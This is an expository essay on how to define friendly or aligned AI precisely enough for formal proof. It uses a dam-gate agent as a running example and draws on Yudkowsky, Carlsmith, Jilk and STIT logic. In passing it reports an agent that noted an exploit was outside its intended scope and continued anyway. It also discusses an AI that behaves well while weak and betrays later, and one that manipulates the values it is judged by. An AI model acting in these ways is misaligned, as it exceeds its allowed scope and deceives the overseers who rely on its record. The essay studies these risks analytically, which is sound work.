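# Defining friendly AI for formal proof: what an agent can do and what it does

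## What a definition of friendliness is for

A friendly AI is an artificial intelligence whose actions are good for people, or at least not harmful to them. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, whatever mechanism inside the machine produces it. He also ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution may work well for a while but fails in the long run.

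Yudkowsky left mostly open which behaviour counts as friendly. He wrote that twenty futurists would give twenty answers, since one pictures an AI that runs a city's traffic and another pictures one that manages all the matter in a solar system. He partly addressed this by letting the answer depend on the AI's job and on the facts. A perfectly friendly traffic controller, for example, has cars drive on whichever side of the road minimises accidents. This turns some of the disagreement into testable questions, but, as Yudkowsky conceded, it does not define friendliness.

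Five years later, his emphasis had shifted to the AI's motivations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a book chapter, used "Friendly AI" for both a body of technique and its product, "an AI created with specified motivations". The term has since gone out of use in research. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of this work, "AI alignment" replaced it from around 2015, and that phrase also has competing definitions.

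### Why its early users wanted proofs

The early work on friendly AI assumed a machine that rewrites its own program many times and grows more capable as it does so. Yudkowsky explained why testing would not be enough for such a machine when he announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a paper on agents that approve the building of successors much like themselves. Suppose that each rewrite has a small, independent chance *p* of corrupting the goals. The chance that the goals survive *n* rewrites is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, that is about 37 per cent after a million rewrites and less than one in twenty thousand after ten million. Tests on sample problems can reduce *p* but not eliminate it, and the remaining risk accumulates with each rewrite. A mathematical proof leaves no such risk at each step, provided its axioms are true. Yudkowsky said he was not promising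 absolute safety, and he based the argument on rewriting inside a computer chip, where events are highly deterministic.

Yudkowsky modeled his approach on how engineers verify chips, such as one with 155 million transistors that can't be patched once it is made. A human engineer chooses the next intermediate result, and a complex theorem-proving program produces the formal derivation. A simple checker then verifies each step, so a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

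The proof would concern the AI's own processing. It would establish that the AI tries to maximise a stated goal function given its beliefs, and that it keeps this property as it modifies itself. *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that this "isn't proof of a physically good outcome". Goertzel suspected that keeping a formally stated goal fixed was not so hard, at least if some of the program's architecture stays hard-wired. He thought the really hard problem was the component that scores how well a possible future fulfils the goal, and keeping those scores true to the original intention as the world changes. If he is right, much of the work is left to whoever writes the goal down.

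### One name, several meanings

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the specification for an AI that acts in many fields has to refer to consequences, along the lines of "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans." A list of good actions is not enough. Their example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If its programmers had typed in a good move for every position, it would have played no better than they did. They could not predict its moves and could be confident only that those moves would tend to lead to won positions.

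The people who used the term had no single specification of this kind, as the LessWrong contributor Chris Hallquist complained in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* ("tabooing" a word means explaining oneself without it). The Singularity Institute's web page defined a friendly AI by actions that are on the whole beneficial to humanity, whereas Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter had defined it by its motivations. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, writing about "oracle" AIs that only answer questions, used the term for "AI systems designed to be of low risk". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used it for an AI with a stable, desirable utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. Hallquist suspected that in some passages the term had yet another meaning, an AI whose motivations are an ideal extrapolation of human values.

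An AI can easily fit one of these meanings and not another. An AI with a slightly flawed extrapolation of human values might still do good on the whole, and an AI with badly chosen motivations still has specified ones. Hallquist also found an argument that the ambiguity weakens. Armstrong and his co-authors had written that if people can design a friendly oracle, they can most likely design a friendly AI without the oracle's restrictions. This makes sense if "friendly" means having a safe utility function, but it does not follow if "friendly" means low risk, because the restrictions may be what keeps the risk low. A reply on behalf of the oracle paper said that Armstrong and his co-authors had meant a utility-based AI, which supports their inference but also confirms that the term was unclear.

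One commenter on Hallquist's post suspected that the term "Friendly AI" served to win people's agreement before they knew what it meant. Another replied that this is unavoidable with any algorithm nobody has yet. Knowing what "quicksort" means, they argued, amounts to knowing how to carry out that standard method of sorting lists, and anyone who knew in enough detail what "Friendly AI" meant would already have its source code. A third answered that "Friendly AI" corresponds to what one wants *from* quicksort. This seems right, and a fair account of what a definition of friendliness is for. One can define a sorted list before anyone has invented a way to sort, and then check any proposed method against that definition. It may also turn out that no program meets the specification, as with the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop.

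### The dam gate

Checking a program against a specification requires a few terms, which a small example can illustrate. An *agent* is a system that receives inputs and selects actions. One example is an AI that runs the gate of a dam above a town. Each day it receives a weather report, normal or stormy, and selects one of three actions: hold the water back, release it slowly, or release it fully. A number gives the value of each result for the people below.

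| Weather | Hold | Release slowly | Release fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 10 | −100 |
| Storm | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Each −100 represents a flooded town. In a storm, water comes over the top if the gate stays shut, so doing nothing is one way to cause a flood.

An *option* is an action that counts as available to the agent in a situation, whether or not the agent takes it. Here the agent has three options in each weather. A *history* is one complete course of events, including the agent's actions and their results. For example, a storm comes, the agent holds, and the town floods. The table contains six one-day histories, three of which end in a flood. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action for every input it might receive, including inputs that never come. With three actions for each of two reports, there are nine policies. The *world model* is the formal description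 of the environment that a proof about the agent relies on. Here it consists of the table and the assumption that the weather report is correct.

A proof about an agent starts from the text of its program and a world model, and derives the friendliness condition, a formal statement that the system must satisfy to count as friendly. Suppose for now that the condition is that no flood occurs in either weather, and that the program is "release slowly, whatever the report". The program releases slowly on both possible reports, and the table gives 10 for normal weather and 0 for a storm. Neither is −100, which completes the proof. Of the nine policies, only one other passes the same check, which is to hold in normal weather and release slowly in a storm. A chess program has far too many inputs to check one by one, so a proof about it has to reason from the structure of the program. Even a valid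 proof applies to a real dam only as far as the world model fits the dam.

### From "could" to "will", and from "has not" to "will not"

The table shows that the agent can release fully and that a full release floods the town, but this doesn't make the agent a menace unless it would choose a full release. Yudkowsky called the leap from what an agent can do to what it will do, with no account of its motives, the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. In his example, someone notes that a more intelligent baker can make a larger cheesecake, infers that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Pessimists commit the fallacy when they argue that nobody should build an AI because it could wipe out humanity, and optimists commit it when they argue that somebody should because it could invent medicines that save millions. Yudkowsky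 also found it in the common claim that friendly AI is impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint in its own code. He replied that an AI able to do this need not want to, just as he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder.

He cautioned that splitting a mind into capability and motive is "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one", and that a machine need not divide that way. He preferred to speak of an *optimization process*, a system that steers the future into a small target region. For example, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport in a strange city can predict the arrival but not the turns. For the dam gate, the missing premise is the policy, which is simpler still, and one can read it from the program without deciding whether the program has motives.

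In his commentary on the 2012 reprint of the chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen compared its advice to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is hard to fault but of no practical use. This is fair as a remark about engineering, because knowing that an inference is invalid does not tell anyone which inference to make instead.

The opposite inference, from good conduct so far to harmlessness, also fails. Suppose the gate has run for a hundred days of normal weather and released slowly on every one of them, for a total value of 1,000. Three policies fit this record. They differ only in what the agent does in a storm, and two of them flood the town on the first stormy day. *Context disaster*, an article on the Alignment Forum, uses barrels to explain the statistical problem. Random draws from barrel A support a guarantee about further draws from barrel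 A, but not about draws from barrel B. The article applies this to an AI that people observe while it is weak and then rely on when it is strong.

The record is even weaker evidence if the agent can work out what its observers hope to see. The same article describes a deal, due on Wednesday, in which a stranger will either hand over a billion dollars or steal ten billion. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday does not help, because both an altruist and a con man would hand them over. The likelihood ratio, which measures how far the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other, is close to 1:1. The philosopher John Danaher had thought rigorous testing before release was a forceful answer to fears about AI, and he was troubled by the implication that no amount of empirical evidence could ever rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky accepted this for evidence from the short-term results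 of outward behaviour and said that the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as records of the AI's reasoning. In the gate example, inspecting the program settles the question that a hundred calm days leave open.

### Three tests for a definition

A definition of friendliness must not rule out an agent merely for being powerful. Power here means the range of goals an agent could achieve from its present situation. If a friendly gate agent is defined as one that *cannot* flood the town, all nine policies fail, including the two good ones, because the agent can choose a full release in either weather. Removing that option does not help. In a storm the agent keeps the town dry by releasing slowly, and as long as it can choose between releasing and holding, it can also flood the town by holding. An agent that can prevent a disaster can generally also let it happen, so a definition that excludes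 agents able to do the second excludes useful agents along with dangerous ones.

**The definition must not count an AI as friendly merely because it is weak.** Suppose a program always picks the largest available flow, but a steel bolt stops the gate from opening fully. The largest available flow is then the slow release, so the program scores 10 in normal weather and 0 in a storm, the same as the best policy in the table. Without the bolt, the same program floods the town in any weather. *Context disaster* describes the general pattern under the heading "more options, more problems". Let *V* stand for what people value, *V*₀ for the value if nobody runs the AI, and *U* for the quantity the AI maximises. The policy that maximises *U* within a narrow set of policies has an expected *V* above *V*₀, but the policy that maximises *U* within a wider set has an expected *V* below *V*₀. For the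 gate in normal weather, *V*₀ is 0 because the gate stays shut, and the expected *V* is 10 with the bolt and −100 without it. The article's example is an AI built to produce smiles, which makes people happy until it can manufacture microscopic smiley faces.

The bolt keeps the town safe while it holds, but a definition that calls this program friendly wrongly attributes that safety to the program. Yudkowsky excluded solutions of this kind in 2001, when he refused to rely on limited intelligence. The trial condition used above, that no flood occurs in either weather, fails as a definition of friendliness because the bolted program meets it.

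**A definition of friendliness must be exact enough to derive results from.** We can't begin to prove that an agent "cares about the townspeople" until we say which facts about its program would make that true. The trial condition meets this requirement well, since the proof took a few lines.

Exactness doesn't prevent error, though. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, who worries that people will prove a design safe and then discover that the proof, or the formal definition of safety it used, was wrong. He added that this happens a lot in cryptography. Yudkowsky's own *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists, among the ways to wipe out humanity, a self-improving AI that provably keeps some property fixed, but whose builders didn't understand enough to choose the right one. In the dam gate example, omitting the storm row from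 the table is enough to allow a flawless proof that a program never floods the town, even if it holds the gate shut in all weather.

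## Choosing what the definition judges

Even with both rows in the table, we still have to choose what a friendliness condition applies to. It could apply to what happened to the town on one day, the record of weather reports and gate movements, the rule by which the agent selects its actions, or the agent's goal. The same gate agent can pass on one of these and fail on another, and each requires a different proof.

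### A single outcome

The people below the dam care about outcomes, and outcomes are the easiest thing to score, because judging a flooded town worse than a dry one takes no theory of the agent. Some researchers therefore call an AI misaligned whenever its behaviour leads to harm. Großmann (2026) criticises this usage in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*.

Judging an agent by the outcome makes the verdict depend on luck. Suppose the weather report, which the world model assumes is correct, is sometimes wrong. A careful agent that holds in normal weather and releases slowly in storms floods the town when a storm follows a normal report, and scores −100. A reckless agent that holds despite a storm report scores 0 if the storm misses the valley. Großmann points out that negligence law avoids this problem by judging people on what they could have known at the time. He imagines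 an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People might reasonably have called that aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on eventual consequences would reclassify the AI long afterward. Such a test also doesn't specify how long to wait before judging.

A single outcome is nearly useless for a proof because one can't deduce anything about the agent's next action from it. One can prove that every outcome an agent will produce is good, but that is a claim about its whole policy.

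### A history of inputs and outputs

A history records both the report and the action, so it distinguishes holding in calm weather from holding in a storm. Jilk (2016) gives the most general definition of this kind in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. In each cycle of his model, the agent sends an output *y* and then receives an input *x*. Its policy selects the next output based on all the outputs and inputs so far. *H* is the set of all finite histories. A *deontology*, a word Jilk borrows from the branch of ethics that judges acts by rules, is a subset *G* of *H* containing the histories that count as Good. For the gate, *G* could contain every history in which a slow release follows each storm report and a full release never follows a normal report. An agent passes if, from any Good history, the action it selects keeps the history Good whatever input comes next.

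Jilk also wants to exclude rules that nobody could keep. He calls a deontology *viable* if the empty history is Good and every Good history can continue as a Good one:

∀(x, y) ∈ G, ∀x′ ∈ X, ∃y′ ∈ Y: (xx′, yy′) ∈ G

This formula is too weak as written because it lets the action *y*′ depend on the input *x*′, which arrives only after the agent acts. For example, under some deontologies the only Good action today might be to hold if tomorrow's weather is normal, and to release slowly if there is a storm. Such a deontology is viable by the formula because there is a Good action for either weather, but an agent that has to act today can't be sure of picking it. Jilk's proof needs a single action that is Good for every next input, so the formula should put "there is an action" before "for every input". More generally, a friendliness condition can fairly demand only what the agent can work out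 when it acts.

A definition that judges endless histories needs a rule for scoring them, and that rule limits what the definition can express. Suppose the score is the long-run average value per day. A gate that floods the town once and delivers 10 on every later day averages 10, the same as a gate that delivers 10 every day and never causes a flood. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a pair of policies like these to show that long-run averages miss a distinction that can be made in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a flood never happens". It also gives a ranking of policies that long-run averages can express but temporal logic cannot.

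Jilk's main result is that, for any deontology that is viable and forbids something, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether it always stays Good. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out such an algorithm for every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The result still allows a proof that a particular program is Good. Jilk's example of an easy case is an agent that outputs no actions, though at the dam this agent would let the town flood in the first storm. He expects proofs for more useful agents to take a lot of work, because each change to the code needs a new proof, and a proof about a learning agent has to cover every history it might learn from.

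Jilk does offer an easier route, a filter that he calls a deontological governor. It lets a proposed action through only if the resulting history is in *G*, and otherwise substitutes an action that qualifies. Engineers prove the filter correct once and can then change the program behind it freely. At the dam, the filter would turn every action proposed during a storm into a slow release. "Friendly" then describes the program and filter together, and the proof has to rule out tampering with the filter. A computer must also be able to check whether a history is in *G*, and someone still has to establish that the histories in *G* are good for the town. He thinks no one can guarantee that for a general AI, because it would take a complete model of physics and of the people the AI deals with.

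### The whole policy

A policy includes how the agent would respond to reports it never receives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) defines one kind of task as a non-empty set of acceptable policies. Each cell below gives the value of one of the gate's nine policies, first in normal weather and then in a storm.

| Action in normal weather | Holds in a storm | Releases slowly in a storm | Releases fully in a storm |
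|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0, −100 | 0, 0 | 0, −100 |
| Release slowly | 10, −100 | 10, 0 | 10, −100 |
| Release fully | −100, −100 | −100, 0 | −100, −100 |

Six of the nine policies, those in the top two rows, cause no flood in normal weather, but only two of those six also cause none in a storm. The other four would therefore pass a test in normal weather even though they flood the town in a storm. Of the nine, slow release in both kinds of weather has the highest value.

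A set of policies can express requirements that a set of one-day histories cannot. Suppose people want the agent to respond to the report by acting differently in a storm than in normal weather. Six policies meet this requirement. No list of permitted one-day histories picks out those six policies, because each of the six histories in the original table belongs to at least one of them. The list would have to permit all six histories, so it would also permit the agent that always holds. Longer histories partly solve this problem, since a two-day history can contain both kinds of weather.

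Ranking policies by average value, instead of listing the acceptable ones, can hide differences that a friendliness condition needs to capture. At a dam that never sees a storm, all three policies in the middle row average 10. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses the general case, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches. No reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank one above the other. Rare storms cause a subtler problem. If a storm comes on a fraction *q* of days, the policy "release slowly in normal weather, hold in a storm" averages 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. The policy "hold in normal weather, release slowly in a storm" averages 0. When storms are rarer than one day in eleven, the ranking puts an agent that floods the town in every storm above one that never floods it. The best policy still ranks first, but a definition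 must also judge imperfect agents sensibly.

The best-known definition that covers every input is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which calls a system "fully aligned" if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. Such inputs include a report that a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning have all hit one bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not a change in the laws of physics. The definition covers only information that arrives through the channels the designers intended. It excludes rewriting the system's internals, just as a soldier's loyalty need not survive arbitrary brain surgery. A system is "practically aligned" if it shows no misaligned behaviour on the inputs it will in fact receive. A gate agent that would hold in a storm to save water can thus be practically aligned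 in a valley without storms, but it isn't fully aligned. Carlsmith says that people ultimately care about practical alignment, and that full alignment is a very desirable way to get it because it doesn't depend on predicting or controlling the inputs.

Carlsmith's definition depends on more than the policy, because he counts behaviour as misaligned only if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market and misjudges a share price has failed without being misaligned. Suppose two gate programs both hold in a storm, one because it is hoarding water and the other because it has miscalculated the reservoir's level. They have the same policy and flood the same town, but only the first is misaligned. He admits that he has no rigorous account of how to attribute a failure to objectives, and suggests that one could drop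 the distinction and consider all catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source.

That fallback suits a proof better because it needs only the policy and the world model. It is also much stricter, because some physically possible input, such as a false weather report, will lead almost any system into error. If the report can be wrong, the agent that holds in normal weather can flood the town through no fault of its own. Of the nine policies, only slow release in all weather never floods it. The gate has an action that is safe either way, but an AI with a more complicated job often won't, and then no agent would count as friendly under a condition that excuses no errors.

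### The goal or intention

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a definition that excuses honest mistakes altogether. An AI *A* is *intent aligned* with a person *H* if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". As Carlsmith explains, *A* doesn't need to share *H*'s tastes. It acts on something like a hypothesis about what *H* wants, such as apples or oranges, and is still aligned if that hypothesis is wrong. A gate agent that believes a false report and holds for the town's sake is also aligned. The definition is appealing because it extends to situations nobody thought to list.

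In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues describe alignment at a very high level as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. They note that even a maximally aligned agent can act against the other's wishes, because it has a false belief or can't carry out its intention. They also list the precise meaning of "overlap" as an open question, and the gate example shows why it matters. The townspeople rank a useful release above no change and no change above a flood. Suppose agent Ada ranks no change first, then the useful release, then the flood, while agent Ben ranks the useful release first, then the flood, then no change. Each agrees with the townspeople on two of the three comparisons, so counting agreements gives them the same score. But Ada holds in normal weather and releases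 slowly in storms, so the town stays dry. Ben releases slowly in normal weather, but when a storm leaves it with a choice between a flood and no change, it picks the flood. A usable measure therefore has to weigh each disagreement by how bad its consequences are.

Jilk objects more harshly that good intentions may be empty. He imagines an agent with a component that can output only "Good" or "Bad". Its developers prove that the component always outputs "Good", and the proof is valid, but the rest of the agent decides what happens. For example, a module in a gate controller could output a decision to protect the town every morning while the motor connected to it opens the gate fully. Jilk sees a milder form of this fault in real work that verifies a robot's high-level reasoning but not its perception or movement. In his view, such work proves something about intentions and leaves out the hard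 part.

In practice, people use intention to classify what AI systems have done. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR called the attack a misalignment incident. One agent had written that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and that they should continue anyway. The attack alone could have been an honest misunderstanding, but a record like this makes that much less likely. However, the record is evidence about one agent on one occasion, and can't serve as a premise for deriving how the next one will behave.

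A proof about goals can be short because it needn't mention the river. Yudkowsky wanted roughly this kind of proof, one showing that an AI tries to maximise a stated goal function given its beliefs. But we can't yet determine what an AI is trying to do, or what H wants, by inspecting a program. Formal theories of intention aim to make this possible for trying. A second argument must then connect the goal to the action, with premises about the agent's competence and whether its beliefs are true.

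### Unlimited power as a test

An agent's goals may be harmless only because it lacks the power to act on them. Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks what an AI's code would do if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If it would cause harm, he considers that a bug now, however remote such power may be. He compares this to NASA finding that an alignment of four planets would crash its code and blow up a rocket's engines. NASA wouldn't dismiss the bug because no such alignment is due for a hundred years. People can't reliably estimate what an advanced AI will be unable to discover or do, so he doesn't want safety to depend on such estimates. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are still worth having as a second line of defence.

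A system can pass the test without using unlimited power well. Yudkowsky would accept one that suspends itself when it notices that something strange has happened. Suspension is a safe response only if the world is safe without the AI. In the dam example, if the agent suspends itself with the gate shut, the next storm floods the town.

Carlsmith instead asks how the actual system, with its actual capabilities, responds to physically possible inputs. He doubts that there is generally a fact about what an arbitrarily capable version of an agent would do. He doesn't think there is a single "omnipotent Joe", let alone a single omnipotent version of a company or of his mother's dog. In his view, someone who wants alignment to survive a gain in capability should name the process that produces the gain, such as a certain kind of retraining. His definition covers a system that responds to some input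 by improving itself in misaligned ways, but he treats later changes to its capabilities as a separate problem.

The two positions are closer than they look. The earlier program always picks the largest available flow, so it must receive information about which flows are available. A steel bolt keeps the gate from opening fully, but the bolt could break. "Full release available" is therefore a physically possible input, and the program would respond to it by flooding the town. The program therefore fails Carlsmith's definition without any appeal to omnipotence.

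Carlsmith's and Yudkowsky's views actually differ on a program that also aims at the largest flow but whose planner never considers a full release, whatever information it receives. It releases slowly in all weather, which is the best policy in the table, so a definition based only on the policy cannot distinguish it from a program written to protect the town. If engineers later install a better planner, the program will flood the town. Carlsmith's view is that the program is fully aligned until then, while Yudkowsky's is that it was defective from the start.

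What one can prove depends largely on how the program is written. If its text states the objective separately from the options, one can add "release fully" to the options and work out what happens. This gives a clear answer to Yudkowsky's question, which the engineers need before they upgrade the planner. A trained neural network usually has no such list to extend, so Carlsmith's doubt is justified there. "Any outcome" also includes outcomes outside any given world model. The gate's table gives no value for diverting the river, so one can't use it to prove anything about an agent that could do so. One can instead name a set of changes, such as the loss of the bolt and the new planner, and prove that the agent's policy stays acceptable under each. This is manageable, but it doesn't protect against unforeseen capabilities, as the omnipotence test was meant to.

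### Two objections to "alignment" as a concept

The word "alignment" may hide disagreement about what is being judged. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, ask what is being aligned, and to what, each time the word is used, and find three competing answers. *Task Reliability* compares measurable behaviour with the developers' intentions. *Social Judiciousness* compares deployed systems, in their social setting, with an outside moral standard. *Takeover Avoidance* concerns what very advanced future systems optimise for. Work on one can damage another. For example, training a model to make fewer things up reduces misinformation but may also make a scheming model more competent. Jha and colleagues compare the conflict to that between "red all over" and "green all over", and conclude that no single ideal can unify the three.

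The conclusion is too strong. Their examples show only that a step towards one aim can be a step away from another, not that the aims are incompatible in the way that being red all over and green all over are. At the gate, three policies deliver the useful release in normal weather and two never cause a flood. An engineer who replaces "hold, then release slowly in a storm" with "release slowly, then hold in a storm" achieves the first aim but gives up the second. Yet one policy satisfies both, and a single specification can require it. This doesn't rule out their narrower claim that the aims compete as research priorities. How much they compete is unknown, and Jha and colleagues leave it to future experiments to measure how often reducing made-up answers also increases the capabilities a scheming model would use.

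"The AI does only what we want" and "the AI does nothing we don't want" are logically equivalent, but people test them differently. They check the first on a fixed task and have to check the second on everything else, so a system can improve on one while getting worse on the other. The gate's four bad policies that pass in normal weather are a small example of this.

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, because people's values differ, conflict and change, and their intentions are hard to pin down. If nobody has fixed those intentions in advance, almost any harm can later count as "unintended". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise reports complaints that work on value alignment is vague and internally inconsistent. These objections show that "human values" doesn't single out one target, but they don't show that alignment with a stated target is undefined.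 Similarly, "taller than" has a clear meaning even though one has to say taller than whom. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats "aligned" this way, holding that it makes sense to ask whether a system is aligned only if one specifies for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Großmann grants most of this, since he accepts that a target fixed in advance is testable in principle and that systems can meet narrow objectives under restricted conditions. "No flood in either weather" is such a target, and exactly two of the nine policies meet it.

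His argument about moving targets is harder to answer. An AI may change the values by which people later judge it. Suppose the gate agent persuades the townspeople to leave the valley, so a flood would harm nobody. If the definition uses people's values at the end, a full release becomes acceptable, partly because of what the agent did. If it uses the table written at the start, the agent gains nothing by persuasion, but it must go on protecting an empty town even if people left for their own reasons. A definition can specify either set of values exactly, but whoever writes it has to choose between them.

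Großmann also argues that individually aligned systems may not be aligned together. For example, a second dam might stand on another river that joins the first above the town. Each gate releases water slowly in a storm and passes on its own, but the combined flow floods the streets. Both proofs are valid, but each relies on a world model with only one dam. The condition then has to apply to pairs of policies, of which there are 81. With ten such dams, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations.

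## Writing down what an agent can bring about and what it does

A friendliness condition, whatever it judges, has to separate claims that people confuse in ordinary speech. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, a study of the duties of self-driving cars, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) distinguish four such claims: that a car *will* change lanes, perhaps only because it hits a slippery patch; that it *can*, whether or not it does; that it *sees to it that* it changes lanes, which makes the change its own doing; and that it *ought to*, though it may fail to. No two of these are equivalent. The temporal logics that engineers normally use to verify cars can express that something always or eventually happens, but they have no symbol for an agent bringing it about.

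### Seeing to it

The philosophers Belnap, Perloff and Xu developed the logic of "seeing to it that", or STIT, which has such a symbol. John Horty then established the study of duties within STIT as a separate subject, as Lyon and van Berkel (2024) recount in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*. STIT represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. A point in the tree is a *moment*, and a complete path through the tree is a *history*. An action rarely settles everything that follows, so the logic identifies it with the set of histories still possible once the agent has taken it. At any moment, the agent's actions divide the possible histories into sets that don't overlap.

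Suppose the gate agent has to set the gate at dawn, before anyone knows the weather. Each row below is one of its actions and each cell is a history.

| Action at dawn | Normal weather follows | A storm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Dry, 0 | Flood, −100 |
| Release slowly | Dry, 10 | Dry, 0 |
| Release fully | Flood, −100 | Flood, −100 |

Let *Hₘ* be the set of histories that pass through the moment *m*, and |A|ₘ the set of those in which the statement A is true. Let Choice(*m*, *h*) be the action at *m* that contains the history *h*. For an agent α, the basic operator, named after the logician Brian Chellas, is then

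*m*/*h* ⊨ [α cstit: A] if and only if Choice(*m*, *h*) ⊆ |A|ₘ

In words, the agent sees to it that A if A holds in every history that its action leaves open. A slow release sees to it that the town stays dry, because both cells in that row are dry. A full release sees to it that the town floods. Holding sees to neither, even on a day when the weather is normal and the town stays dry, because that outcome depends on the weather as well as the action.

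The Chellas operator has an odd consequence when nothing the agent does makes a difference. Suppose a storm has arrived and the gate has rusted shut. The agent can order any of its three actions, but the gate won't move, and the town floods in every history. The flood is *settled*, meaning that it is true throughout *Hₘ*. Any action is then a subset of the flood histories, so by the formula above the agent sees to the flood. By the same formula it also sees to it that two and two make four. The *deliberative* version removes these cases by adding that A could have failed:

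*m*/*h* ⊨ [α dstit: A] if and only if Choice(*m*, *h*) ⊆ |A|ₘ and |A|ₘ ≠ *Hₘ*

With the gate stuck, the agent no longer sees to the flood. This is right if the gate rusted by itself, but too lenient if the agent jammed it the day before. The storm was still uncertain that day, and the flood was already settled on the day of the storm, so the agent never sees to the flood. When it jammed the gate, it instead saw to the conditional "if a storm comes, the town floods". Holding at dawn sees to the same conditional. A friendliness condition written in this logic therefore has to cover conditional harms as well as floods. Otherwise an agent can satisfy it while ensuring that the town floods if a storm comes.

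The placement of "not" matters just as much. "The agent does not see to a flood" is true in four of the six histories, including the one in which the agent holds and a storm floods the town. "The agent sees to it that there is no flood" is true only in the two with a slow release.

STIT also constrains the shape of the tree. Agents that act at the same moment can't block one another, so every combination of their actions must leave at least one history possible. If we treat the weather as a second agent, each gate action has to be compatible with each kind of weather, as it is in the table. An agent also can't choose today between histories that separate only tomorrow. If the gate agent will have all three actions again tomorrow, nothing it does today sees to it that tomorrow's release is slow, even if its program makes the slow release certain. The tree takes the agent's options as given,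 and it is unclear why more than one action should count as open for a deterministic program.

### Ability, and Kenny's objections

STIT defines ability as the possibility of seeing to it. With ◇ for "in at least one history through this moment", the agent can bring about A when

◇[α dstit: A]

At dawn the gate agent can flood the town, and it can also keep the town dry. Both statements are true in all six histories because they depend on the whole table, whichever row the agent picks. "The agent sees to a flood" is true only in the bottom row. So we can say without contradiction, and without mentioning motives, that an agent that releases the water slowly can flood the town but does not.

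The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability can't be a kind of possibility at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), he rejected two principles that hold for possibility in standard logics:

A → ◇A

◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B)

Kenny challenged the principle that whatever happens is possible with the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. The hit was possible, since it happened, but the player doesn't have the ability to hit the bull. One can answer this by using a weaker logic without this principle. It is harder to give up the principle that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible, since even the weakest standard logic of possibility contains it. Kenny's counterexample is a pack of cards held face down. He can pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but he can't do the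 same for a red card, or for a black one.

STIT handles both cases correctly. The dart hits the bull in one history, but the action "throw" also contains all the histories in which it misses, so no action of the player's sees to a hit. Drawing a card guarantees "red or black" without guaranteeing either colour. Similarly, in the gate example, a slow release guarantees a value of 10 or 0, but no action guarantees 10 and none guarantees 0. Kenny was right about the operator ◇ alone, but STIT puts a second operator inside it that ranges over all the histories in an action, and the combination doesn't obey the two principles. The philosopher Mark Brown gave Kenny a similar reply in 1988, relating each possible world to sets of worlds instead of single worlds.

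This answer is so strict that a champion who hits the bull 99 times in 100 can't see to it either, since a miss in even one open history rules it out. If the dam's motor fails once in a million days, and the model includes that failure, the gate agent can no longer keep the town dry. This is tolerable in a proof, because whoever writes the world model can leave the failure out and state the omission as an assumption. But it is a poor account of skill, which has more to do with how often an agent would succeed if it tried.

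STIT ability also belongs to a particular moment. Philosophers distinguish the *specific* ability of a tennis player at the service line with ball and racquet from the *general* ability of a player miles from any court. A gate agent whose gate has a steel bolt is like the second player. It can't release fully today, and the formula for today doesn't specify what it would do once the bolt was removed.

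### Having a winning action without knowing which

An agent has one attempt to open a safe with a three-digit code it has never seen. It has a thousand possible actions, and one of them opens the safe. So ◇[α dstit: the safe opens] is true, even though the agent doesn't know which action that is and can't be relied on to choose it.

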